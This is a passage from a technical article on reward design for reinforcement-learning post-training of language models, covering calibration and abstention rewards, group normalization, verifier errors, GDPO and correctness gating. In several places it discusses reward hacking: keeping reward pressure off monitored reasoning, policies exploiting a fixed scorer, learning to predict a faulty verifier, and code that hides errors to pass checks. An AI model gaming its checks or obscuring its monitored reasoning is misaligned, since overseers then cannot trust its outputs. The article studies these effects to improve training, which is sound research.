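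In one compromise, the policy writes a separate solution after its reasoning, and only that solution receives the process score. This encourages the model to give readers a valid explanation, and no reward acts directly on the reasoning that developers monitor. The separation can't be complete, because the same parameters produce both texts and habits learned in one may spread to the other. Developers would still need to compare what the model does with what its reasoning mentions, as Google did.

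## Scoring whether the model knows when it is right

An answer is more useful when the reader knows how far to trust it. Scores for correctness and reasoning don't give the reader this information, because a model can be as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. A reliability score can measure calibration, willingness to abstain, or consistency across repeated attempts.

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30. Willingness to abstain means declining to answer when the model would probably be wrong. Consistency means giving the same answer, with similar confidence, each time the same question is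 asked.

A model can do well on one of calibration, consistency and abstention without doing well on the others. Suppose it is right on 60% of questions and states 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it never abstains, and its confidence doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with AUROC, the chance that a random right answer carries higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. This model's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. A model that gives the same wrong date twenty times with 95% confidence is consistent but badly calibrated. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything abstains when it should, but also on questions it could have answered correctly.

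### Why a pass-or-fail reward favors guessing

If a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining always earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever p is above 0. This incentive carries over to the advantages in GRPO. Suppose six of eight rollouts abstain, and one of the two that guess is right. The right guess gets an advantage of +2.47 and every other rollout gets −0.35, so guessing averages +1.06. If both guesses are wrong, all eight advantages are 0, so guessing never does worse than abstaining.

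This reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so nothing keeps that confidence accurate. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence also grew.

Calibration doesn't worsen in every reasoning model. Tu and colleagues, who found that reasoning models left far fewer factual questions unanswered, also compared calibration on the questions that both models in a pair attempted. ECE rose from 0.598 to 0.684 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and barely changed for the 32-billion one. It fell from 0.496 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.317 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

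### Making wrong answers costly

A designer can remove the incentive to guess by giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

L is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. With L = 1, the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with L = 3, when it is more than 75% likely.

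*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) set L = 1. It used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents and a language model as the judge. In the comparison run, abstentions and wrong answers both scored −1.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
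| +1 if right, 0 if abstaining, −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Treating abstentions separately halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. This model is better for a user if a wrong answer does more than about 0.18 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Averaged over four benchmarks, wrong answers fell by 28.9 points and right answers by 7.8, which raises that threshold to about 0.27. Wei and colleagues' main measure, "truthfulness", is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. The training reward is the same quantity, so the model trained on it has an advantage on this measure.

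They also tested rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining. Under these rewards, the model should answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. Abstentions rose as predicted, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, while accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%.

With L = 1, an abstention gets a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones in its group, because the group's average reward is then below 0. GRPO therefore encourages abstaining on questions the policy usually gets wrong and discourages it on the rest, without needing labels for which questions are too hard. When Wei and colleagues added such labels, based on 256 attempts at each question before training, truthfulness on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the policy learned.

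### Paying for honest confidence

Abstaining is all or nothing, and a reader may prefer a tentative answer marked 60%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and use the reward

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

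$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

If an answer has probability p = 0.6 of being right, stating 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, stating 100% earns 0.20 and stating 0% earns 0. The average reward is always highest when the stated confidence q equals p. That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

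The reward in *TruthRL* is a special case. An answer given with 100% confidence earns +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and an answer given with 0% confidence earns 0 either way. If a policy could state only those two values, its reward would be exactly the one in *TruthRL*, with 0% confidence in place of "I don't know".

Some scoring rules reward honest confidence without rewarding good answers. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes without limit. When it is added to a correctness reward, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and honestly stated confidence earns about −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it is the better choice unless the model has at least about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. The model trained with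 the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, while the model trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. On real questions, the logarithmic version didn't fall into this behavior but did slightly worse than the Brier version. When the researchers removed the correctness reward and trained whole responses on the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero.

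### What the calibration reward achieved

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The last two columns show averages over six benchmarks the model hadn't trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
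|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate model to rate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Correctness and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. It also made confidence informative, raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. The abstention run was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the test prompt prohibited abstaining and required a percentage, which its model hadn't learned to give.

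Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from extra reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the calibration-trained model reached 0.09 without that analysis.

Repeating the experiment on other models and tasks gave similar but smaller gains. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy within a point of ordinary training. Training on mathematics lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at about the same accuracy, but accuracy on unrelated benchmarks was 1.6 points lower.

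An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and averages can make calibration look better or worse than it is. On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated because its confidence was 85% to 100% on every question and it happened to get about 90% right.

Damani and colleagues tested consistency separately. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in the competing answers. This total should not exceed 100%. The totals clustered near 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar benchmarks, so the model was still too confident in contradictory answers, though less so than the correctness-trained model.

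### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues retested this reward on Qwen3-8B and found noticeably lower accuracy than with plain GRPO. They attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Confident responses are right more often than hesitant ones, so an update that makes an overconfident model less confident also makes some of its better responses less likely. Their proof holds accuracy fixed when computing the calibration update. In actual training, an update can also reduce overconfidence by making the model right more often, so the proof identifies one of several effects without showing that it outweighs the others.

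Their remedy gives the reasoning tokens only the correctness reward and the confidence tokens only a calibration reward. The target for confidence combines the rollout's own result with its group's success rate, which is steadier than a single 1 or 0. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this matched GRPO's accuracy, beat Damani and colleagues' reward by 4.3% and reduced ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128. However, the group's success rate is the same for every rollout in the group, so it can't train the policy to report lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

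Damani and colleagues had tried a similar separation, starting from a model already trained for correctness. This approach kept accuracy at 62.0%, but its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the joint reward. The two teams disagree about whether to separate the signals, and they used different models, tasks and starting points. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) agrees with the critics, arguing that earlier methods generally fail to balance accuracy and calibration.

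Another limit is that training can reinforce only the confidence values that appear in rollouts, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model always writes 95% or 100%, no rollout receives the reward for writing 60%. The policy may never sample the honest confidence value, even though it would maximize expected reward, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the reward as an incentive for calibration and not a guarantee.

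Extensions can spoil that incentive. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) scores confidence at every step of an agent's task and adds a bonus of 4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, to stop confidence collapsing to 0 or 1. The bonus peaks at 50%, so it pulls the best-scoring confidence toward 50% and away from the true chance of success. If the bonus has a tenth of the Brier score's weight, a model that is 90% likely to succeed scores best by stating about 79%. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains how confidence is ordered within a group, and trains the model to be less confident when the input image is corrupted.

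### How group normalization can reverse the incentive

The algebra above concerns average rewards, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, all four rollouts in a group give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. Two rollouts state 70% confidence and two state 99%. The 99% rollouts score 0.09 higher than the others when the answer is right and 0.49 lower when it is wrong, so stating 70% gives a higher average reward. GRPO's division makes the two gaps the same size, so the higher-scoring pair always gets an advantage of +0.87 and the other pair −0.87. Since the 99% rollouts score higher 70% of the time, their average advantage is +0.35, and training pushes the policy towards overconfidence.

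Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this in training. They used the logarithmic score to reward models for predicting chance events. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO drove predictions to the lowest or highest value available, with an ECE of 0.239. Without the division, ECE was 0.002. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, with almost no difference in accuracy. They didn't train with the Brier score, but their calculations show the same bias in the advantages computed from it.

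Damani and colleagues leave out the division, as does *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). The honesty result still holds without it, because subtracting the mean doesn't change which claim gets the higher reward on average.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty L for wrong answers. If two rollouts abstain and two give the same wrong answer, the advantages are ±0.87 whether L is 1 or 3. So if the policy always gives the same answer when it doesn't abstain, answering is better than abstaining once that answer is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever the value of L. Wei and colleagues use L = 1, for which the threshold would be 50% even without the division.

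### When the verifier is wrong

With a faulty verifier, the policy learns to predict the verifier's verdict. If the false positive rate is 0.1 and the false negative rate is 0.3, an answer with probability p of being right passes with probability 0.1 + 0.6p. A policy trained on the Brier score should then state 70% confidence for an answer that is certainly right and 10% for one that is certainly wrong. The stated confidence no longer matches the probability of being right, but answers that are more likely to be right still get higher confidence and higher rewards. If the errors are random and the developer knows both rates, they can convert the stated confidence back to the probability of being right.

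A penalty for wrong answers is less forgiving, because answering beats abstaining on average only if the chance of passing exceeds L/(1 + L). With L = 1, the policy should now answer only when p is above 67%. With L = 3, the chance of passing must exceed 75%, which even a certain answer doesn't reach, so the best policy never answers. Wei and colleagues saw such a collapse when they replaced their judging model with a rule. The policy abstained on 96.4% of questions and got the other 3.6% wrong. The formula predicts this collapse whenever a rule rejects at least half of all correct answers.

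Damani and colleagues found that verifier errors could destabilize training on mathematics, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Their HotpotQA runs used exact string matching for both training and testing. An ECE of 0.03 therefore shows that the model can predict whether its string will match, which may differ from predicting whether its answer is right. Some of the higher error on the six other benchmarks could come from the change of grader, since a language model graded four of them.

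### Rewarding confidence itself

Calibration rewards compare confidence with a verdict. A self-certainty reward uses confidence alone, usually measured by how concentrated the policy's token probabilities are. The confidence score in the Dimension-level Reward Model is also of this kind, and it did worse than chance at selecting answers. Majority voting is similar in that it treats the most common answer among the rollouts as correct.

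These rewards amplify whatever the policy already favors. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, the reward makes A more likely, so the next round rewards A more dependably, until only A remains. This helps when A is right. Gupta and Joshi report that majority voting on a small set of test questions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024. When A is wrong, the policy becomes certain of a wrong answer and no later reward can correct it.

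A wrong majority answer can still produce mostly correct rewards early in training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of rewards were. Wrong rollouts were scattered over many answers, so most of them didn't match the wrong majority and correctly scored 0. This protection disappears as the policy converges. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In that study, every reward based on the policy's own outputs eventually collapsed when training used a full corpus. Even the most stable settings collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps.

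A policy trained on certainty scores from a fixed copy of the model still learned to exploit that copy by about step 100. When the current policy scored itself instead, training remained stable for 150 steps, but longer runs in other work collapsed. Average accuracy can also hide how many problems a model has stopped solving. Across three models trained by majority vote, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% became solvable, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

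### Giving a weak verifier extra votes

A designer can also weight each source of the score by how reliable it is. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) apply this to majority voting in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their models train on the test questions without the answers. A small language model translates each rollout's calculations into Python, runs the code and checks whether the output matches the rollout's answer. A rollout that passes gets several votes (five in the best setting), and any other rollout gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and rollouts that match it receive a reward of 1.

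Only 25% to 39% of the rollouts this verifier approved were right, depending on the policy. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, it had 25% precision, 51.5% recall and 73.2% accuracy. Those figures imply that about 13% of rollouts were right and that the verifier passed about 24% of the wrong ones. The low precision mostly reflects how rarely the policy succeeds. The verdict is still informative, since Youden's J is about 0.28 and a rollout that passes is nearly twice as likely to be right as an average one.

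Suppose 12 of 64 rollouts give the right answer, 16 share one wrong answer, and the rest give scattered answers. Simple majority voting picks the wrong answer. If the verifier passes 6 of the 12 and 4 of the 16, the right answer wins by 36 votes to 32.

Hard filtering counts only the rollouts that pass, so it discards the evidence in the other votes. Suppose 40 rollouts give the right answer and 8 share a wrong one, but the verifier often fails to translate the correct method and passes only 2 of the 40 and 4 of the 8. Filtering picks the wrong answer by 4 votes to 2. If every rollout keeps its vote and each one that passes gets four extra votes, the right answer wins by 48 to 24.

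In Liao and colleagues' experiments, the weighted vote beat simple majority voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. The Qwen mathematics model improved from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, and its average over the three benchmarks rose from 45.9% to 48.8%. Many of the individual gains are smaller than the variation between evaluation runs, so the consistent improvement across combinations is better evidence than any single gain. Doubling the votes of approved rollouts worked almost as well as multiplying them by five, while hard filtering made results worse.

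The weight doesn't help when the verifier gives no useful signal. When a half-billion-parameter model wrote the code, the labels became less stable than simple majority labels. The gain was much larger with a dependable check. On logic puzzles that a solver can test, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while training on simple majority labels lowered it to 48.6%.

Outside evidence also helps when it covers only some of the problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were selected at random.

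## Combining several rewards in one update

An update multiplies the change for each token by one advantage, so separate scores for correctness, reasoning and confidence have to be combined into a single number before the policy can learn from them. One objection to scoring them separately is that a designer might as well add them up at the start, as DeepSeek did with accuracy and format.

### Is one number enough?

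The same disagreement exists about reinforcement learning in general. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximizing a reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception and language. They define a reward as a single number, which can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations miss some trade-offs. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for clarity, another scores 0.3 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.55 on both. A designer who wants neither property neglected would choose the third. But no weighted average ranks it first, because whatever the weights, it gets 0.55 and the better of the other two gets at least 0.6. A single number can still rank the third response first if it is calculated differently,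 for example by taking the lower of the two scores.

Their other example is strict priority, where any gain in one property outweighs every possible gain in another. A single number can't express this if both scores vary continuously, but it can if the more important score is pass-or-fail and the bonus for the other is small enough. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of search agents, adds a quarter of a retrieval score to an answer score, both between 0 and 1. A fully correct answer then always outranks a completely wrong one. A partly correct answer can still rank below a less correct one, since an answer score of 0.5 with no retrieval bonus loses to 0.3 with the full bonus. To choose the weight, the researchers tried several values on 3,840 saved rollouts and checked how often the bonus reversed a ranking or the sign of an advantage.

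*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) later specified the conditions a goal must meet for a single cumulative reward to express it. The question then became which goals meet those conditions, rather than whether the hypothesis is true or false.

Two of Vamplew and colleagues' arguments for separate scores hold even if every update combines the scores into one number. Separate scores help developers find out what went wrong, and they make it easier to change priorities later. A developer who stored only the sum would have to run every verifier again to try new weights.

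The objection also omits a step between the scores and the advantage, in which GRPO subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Normalizing each score before adding them gives a different result from normalizing the sum.

### Normalizing before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, normalize each reward within the group and then add the results. The name stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. For rollout i and rewards numbered by k,

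$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - m_k}{s_k}.$$

Here m_k and s_k are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward k, and w_k is its weight. GDPO then rescales these totals across the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The examples below omit this rescaling, which doesn't change the order of the rollouts.

Suppose one of four rollouts has the right answer but lacks the required tags, two have the tags but a wrong answer, and the last has a wrong answer and no tags.

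| Rollout | Correctness | Format | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no tags | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| Wrong, tags | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Wrong, tags | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Wrong, no tags | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

The sums are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the right answer and the two wrong ones the same advantage. GDPO first normalizes correctness to +1.50, −0.50, −0.50 and −0.50, and format to −0.87, +0.87, +0.87 and −0.87, then adds them to get the last column. Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, would also give the first three rollouts equal advantages because their sums are equal.

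GDPO's advantages also depend on how many rewards a rollout earns. If one of two rollouts passes both checks and the other fails both, GRPO gives them advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, the same as when they differ on only one check. GDPO gives ±1.41 when they differ on both and ±0.71 when they differ on one.

Separate normalization doesn't always recover a lost signal. Suppose two of three rollouts are correct but lack the format tags, and the third is wrong but has them. The correctness rewards are then (1, 1, 0) and the format rewards are (0, 0, 1). Normalizing each separately gives (+0.58, +0.58, −1.15) for correctness and (−0.58, −0.58, +1.15) for format, so with equal weights every total is 0. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO gives nonzero advantages, but that is true only of each reward separately, not of the total.

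With two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards, GDPO assigns zero to every rollout whenever all the sums in a group are equal, because either every rollout has the same scores or one reward is 1 exactly where the other is 0. With three rewards, GDPO can assign nonzero values even when the sums are equal. For example, the rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) give each of four rollouts a sum of 1, but GDPO assigns +0.13 to the first two rollouts and −0.13 to the others.

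### Rare successes and rare mistakes

The right answer in the table got the largest advantage because only one rollout was right, not because correctness matters more than format. If one rollout had the tags and two were right, the wrong answer with tags would get +0.63 and the right answers +0.37. GDPO gives a larger advantage for whichever property is rarer in the group, so a designer who cares more about one property still has to set the weights.

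This helps when the rare property is a real success that the policy has only begun to achieve, but it is dangerous when the property is a verifier's mistake. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are right, and a second verifier scores the reasoning. It rejects 15 rollouts and wrongly approves one, whose answer is also wrong. GRPO on the summed rewards gives this rollout an advantage of +0.85, the same as the eight right answers. GDPO gives it +2.78, almost four times the +0.72 it gives each right answer. A reward that a verifier seldom grants therefore needs a particularly low false positive rate.

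Normalization can also amplify noise in graded scores. If a judge gives two rollouts 0.70 and two others 0.71, the difference may be noise, but normalization gives it as much influence as a difference between right and wrong. Normalization also suits calibration rewards poorly, because the division can cause overconfidence.

### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the first, two small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools. Their rewards were a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. Accuracy is averaged over three parts of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark, and over five training runs.

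| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B format | 3B accuracy | 3B format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures for both models. Tied sums may explain little of this gain, because they are less common when one score can take many values. The correctness score also had six times the range of the format score, so it could dominate the plain sum. GDPO removes that imbalance. The comparison doesn't include a GRPO run with a larger weight on format, which would show how much of the gain comes from rebalancing alone.

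The second task was mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens. A response earned one point for a right answer and another for staying within the limit. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks. It was more accurate in ten combinations, less accurate in four and tied in one, so its advantage in accuracy was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. GRPO was more accurate by less than a percentage point on MATH and OlympiadBench with the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and on AMC and Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, with Qwen3-4B.

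The largest gap was on AIME with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where GDPO scored 29.4% and GRPO 23.1%. GRPO's correctness reward started to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps, so an earlier checkpoint might have narrowed the gap. Neither method beat the untrained model's 29.8%, but 91.5% of that model's responses were over the limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO.

GDPO may control length more tightly because of the weight it gives to rare events. Both methods brought nearly all responses under the length limit within about 100 steps, so exceeding it became rare. If 15 of 16 rollouts are under the limit, the remaining one gets −3.75 for length. If that rollout is one of eight with the right answer, its total is −2.78, while wrong answers within the limit get −0.72. GDPO then discourages a right answer that is slightly too long much more than a wrong answer within the limit.

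The third task was programming. One reward was the share of tests passed, and another went to correct programs within the length limit. Some runs added a third reward for code that ran without an error. The table shows averages over four benchmarks.

| Rewards | Method | Tests passed | Over the limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| Tests and length | GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
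| Tests and length | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Tests, length and errors | GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Tests, length and errors | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was that it passed more tests. With three, it passed about as many tests as GRPO (slightly fewer on two of the four benchmarks) and did better on length and errors. Adding the third reward to GDPO cut errors by about a third but lowered the share of tests passed by 1.4 points. Fewer errors don't necessarily mean better programs, because a program can avoid an error message by catching the error and printing nothing.

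### Why lowering a weight may change little

The mathematics models learned to keep their responses short before they learned to answer correctly, because shortness is easier to learn. To counter this, Liu and colleagues tried reducing the weight on length. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tested length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 with the 7-billion-parameter model. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 points and did not always rise as expected, while at 0.25 it clearly rose.

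They explain this by the difference in difficulty between the two goals. A comparison of average rewards shows why the threshold is so low. Let p_long be the chance of a right answer when the policy writes as much as it likes, and p_short the chance when it stays within the limit. With a length weight of w, a long response earns p_long on average and a short one earns p_short + w. Being brief therefore pays whenever

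$$w > p_{\text{long}} - p_{\text{short}}.$$

Lowering the weight w from 1 to 0.5 changes which choice is better only on problems where shortening the response lowers accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to meet this condition. With GDPO and a weight of 1, the model's AIME accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, while almost all its responses came under the length limit.

As with HERO's narrow range of scores, GRPO's normalization can cancel a weight completely. When every answer in a group is wrong, a bonus of 0.25 produces the same advantages as a bonus of 1. So even the small retrieval bonus in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* produces full-sized updates when all the answers in a group get the same correctness score.

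### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues got better results by conditioning the easy reward on the hard one, so that a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct. A short response therefore earned (1 + w) × p_short on average.

On a hard problem, a policy might have a 30% chance of success at full length and 10% within the length limit. With a separate length reward, a short response earns more on average whenever that reward's weight is above 0.2. With the conditioned reward and a weight of 1, a short response earns 0.2 on average and a long one 0.3. On an easy problem, with chances of 95% and 90%, the short response still earns more. The conditioned reward therefore lets the policy use extra tokens on the problems where they most improve its chance of success.

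The next table shows the effect on the 7-billion-parameter model, with both weights at 1. The last column averages accuracy over all five benchmarks.

| Length reward | Method | AIME accuracy | AIME over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| For any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| For any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
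| For short correct responses | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| For short correct responses | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

With GDPO, the extra length was mostly on hard problems. The share of overlong responses rose by 12.1 points on AIME but only 1.3 on MATH, and AIME accuracy rose above the untrained model's. With GRPO, accuracy improved on AIME but fell on three other benchmarks, so the average didn't change. Conditioning also made the reward weight more useful, since lowering the weight on the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong responses under both methods.

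### How a weighted sum rewarded worse answers

A policy can also sacrifice correctness for easy rewards other than the one for brevity. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent on a weighted sum of five reward terms. The agent earned points for answering correctly and for basing its answer on the passages it retrieved. It lost points for running many searches, repeating queries and making malformed tool calls.

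At first, both the reward and the agent's answers improved. Around step 500, the answers exactly matched the reference on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 they matched on 19.9%, although the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score to about 88%. The run collapsed at step 1,302 as responses became too long. Doubling the length limit only delayed the collapse to step 1,416, so Verma blamed the form of the reward.

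This is the same trade-off as with length. A policy that gains 0.25 in bonuses and loses 7 points of accuracy raises its average reward by 0.18. Capping the bonuses so that a right answer always outranks a wrong one doesn't prevent this, because the cap applies to individual responses and the policy can still raise its average reward by collecting more bonuses while getting fewer answers right.

Verma's solution was to multiply the other four terms by a gate that depends on correctness. F is the answer's score from 0 to 1, B is the sum of the other terms, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

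$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B.$$

The gate is 0 for a wrong answer, about 0.31 for a half-right one and about 0.73 for a fully right one, so grounding no longer adds to the reward when the answer is completely wrong.

Unlike a simple switch, this smooth gate gives partly right answers a graded bonus. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that isn't an advantage here because GRPO never differentiates the reward. Because B includes the penalties, the gate also cancels them when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer after twenty repeated searches scores 0, the same as a wrong answer after one. To discourage wasteful searching on every question, a designer would need to leave those penalties outside the gate.

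In a later comparison, an agent trained with the extra terms but no gate finished training but did worse than the gated agent, while one rewarded only for correct answers collapsed into excessive tool use after about 600 steps. The gate can't help an agent that almost never gets anything right, because the gate stays shut. Verma suggests starting such an agent with imitation training, giving it partial credit or using easier problems.

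Verma also tried normalizing the five terms separately, in a method developed independently of NVIDIA's but with the same initials. None of the four versions beat the gated sum. Verma blames correlations between the terms, since an agent that searches more tends to ground its answers better but scores worse on the cost term. But a plain sum contains the same conflict. Normalization may also have hurt by giving a minor penalty the same spread as correctness, and Verma attributes the fourth version's failure to a diluted correctness signal. One version ran out of memory and another was unstable, so these runs are weak evidence against separate normalization in general.

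### Counting the process score only for right answers

A gate can do the same for reasoning. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, trained models that answer questions about images. For each problem they kept a reference solution whose steps an existing dataset had labeled as correct. The process score is the share of steps in the policy's response whose results match a step in the reference, in the same order. With each term between 0 and 1, the reward is

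$$R = 0.10\,\text{format} + 0.25\,\text{right} + 0.75\,\text{right} \times \text{process} \times (1 + 0.15\,\text{consistent}).$$

"Consistent" means that the final answer agrees with the last step. A wrong answer in the proper format gets a reward of 0.10, however good its steps are. A right answer gets 0.35 if none of its steps match, and about 1.21 if all of them match and the answer is consistent.

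The gate keeps rewards for right answers above those for wrong ones, but GRPO can still discourage some right answers. Suppose four of eight rollouts follow the reference and earn 1.21, three are wrong and earn 0.10, and one reaches the right answer by a valid method with different intermediate results. That last rollout earns 0.35, which is below the group's average of 0.69, so its advantage is about −0.60. With a plain correctness reward, its advantage would be positive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that valid alternative solutions may get incomplete credit.

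The process score also doesn't measure how much of the reference a response covers. It can lower the reward for steps that don't match the reference, but not for leaving steps out. A one-step response that states the right answer would match the reference's last step and get full marks.

The full training procedure, which also included imitation training and exercises in finding mistakes, raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 points for Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested versions without those exercises but none without the gate, and report single checkpoints, so the results don't show how much the gate contributed.

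### Using the process score only when every answer is wrong

The gate does nothing when every rollout is wrong, which is common on hard problems. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got every rollout wrong on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH and 82.9% of those in *DAPO*'s harder training set. *VeriGate* uses process scores only when every rollout in a group is wrong. When a group has both right and wrong rollouts, it runs ordinary GRPO on correctness alone.

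When every rollout fails, a process reward model scores each step. *VeriGate* adds up the scores from each step to the end of the response, then normalizes these totals across all steps in the group. Each token's advantage is the normalized total for its step. *DeepSeekMath* normalizes the step scores before adding them, so the two methods can produce different updates from the same scores.

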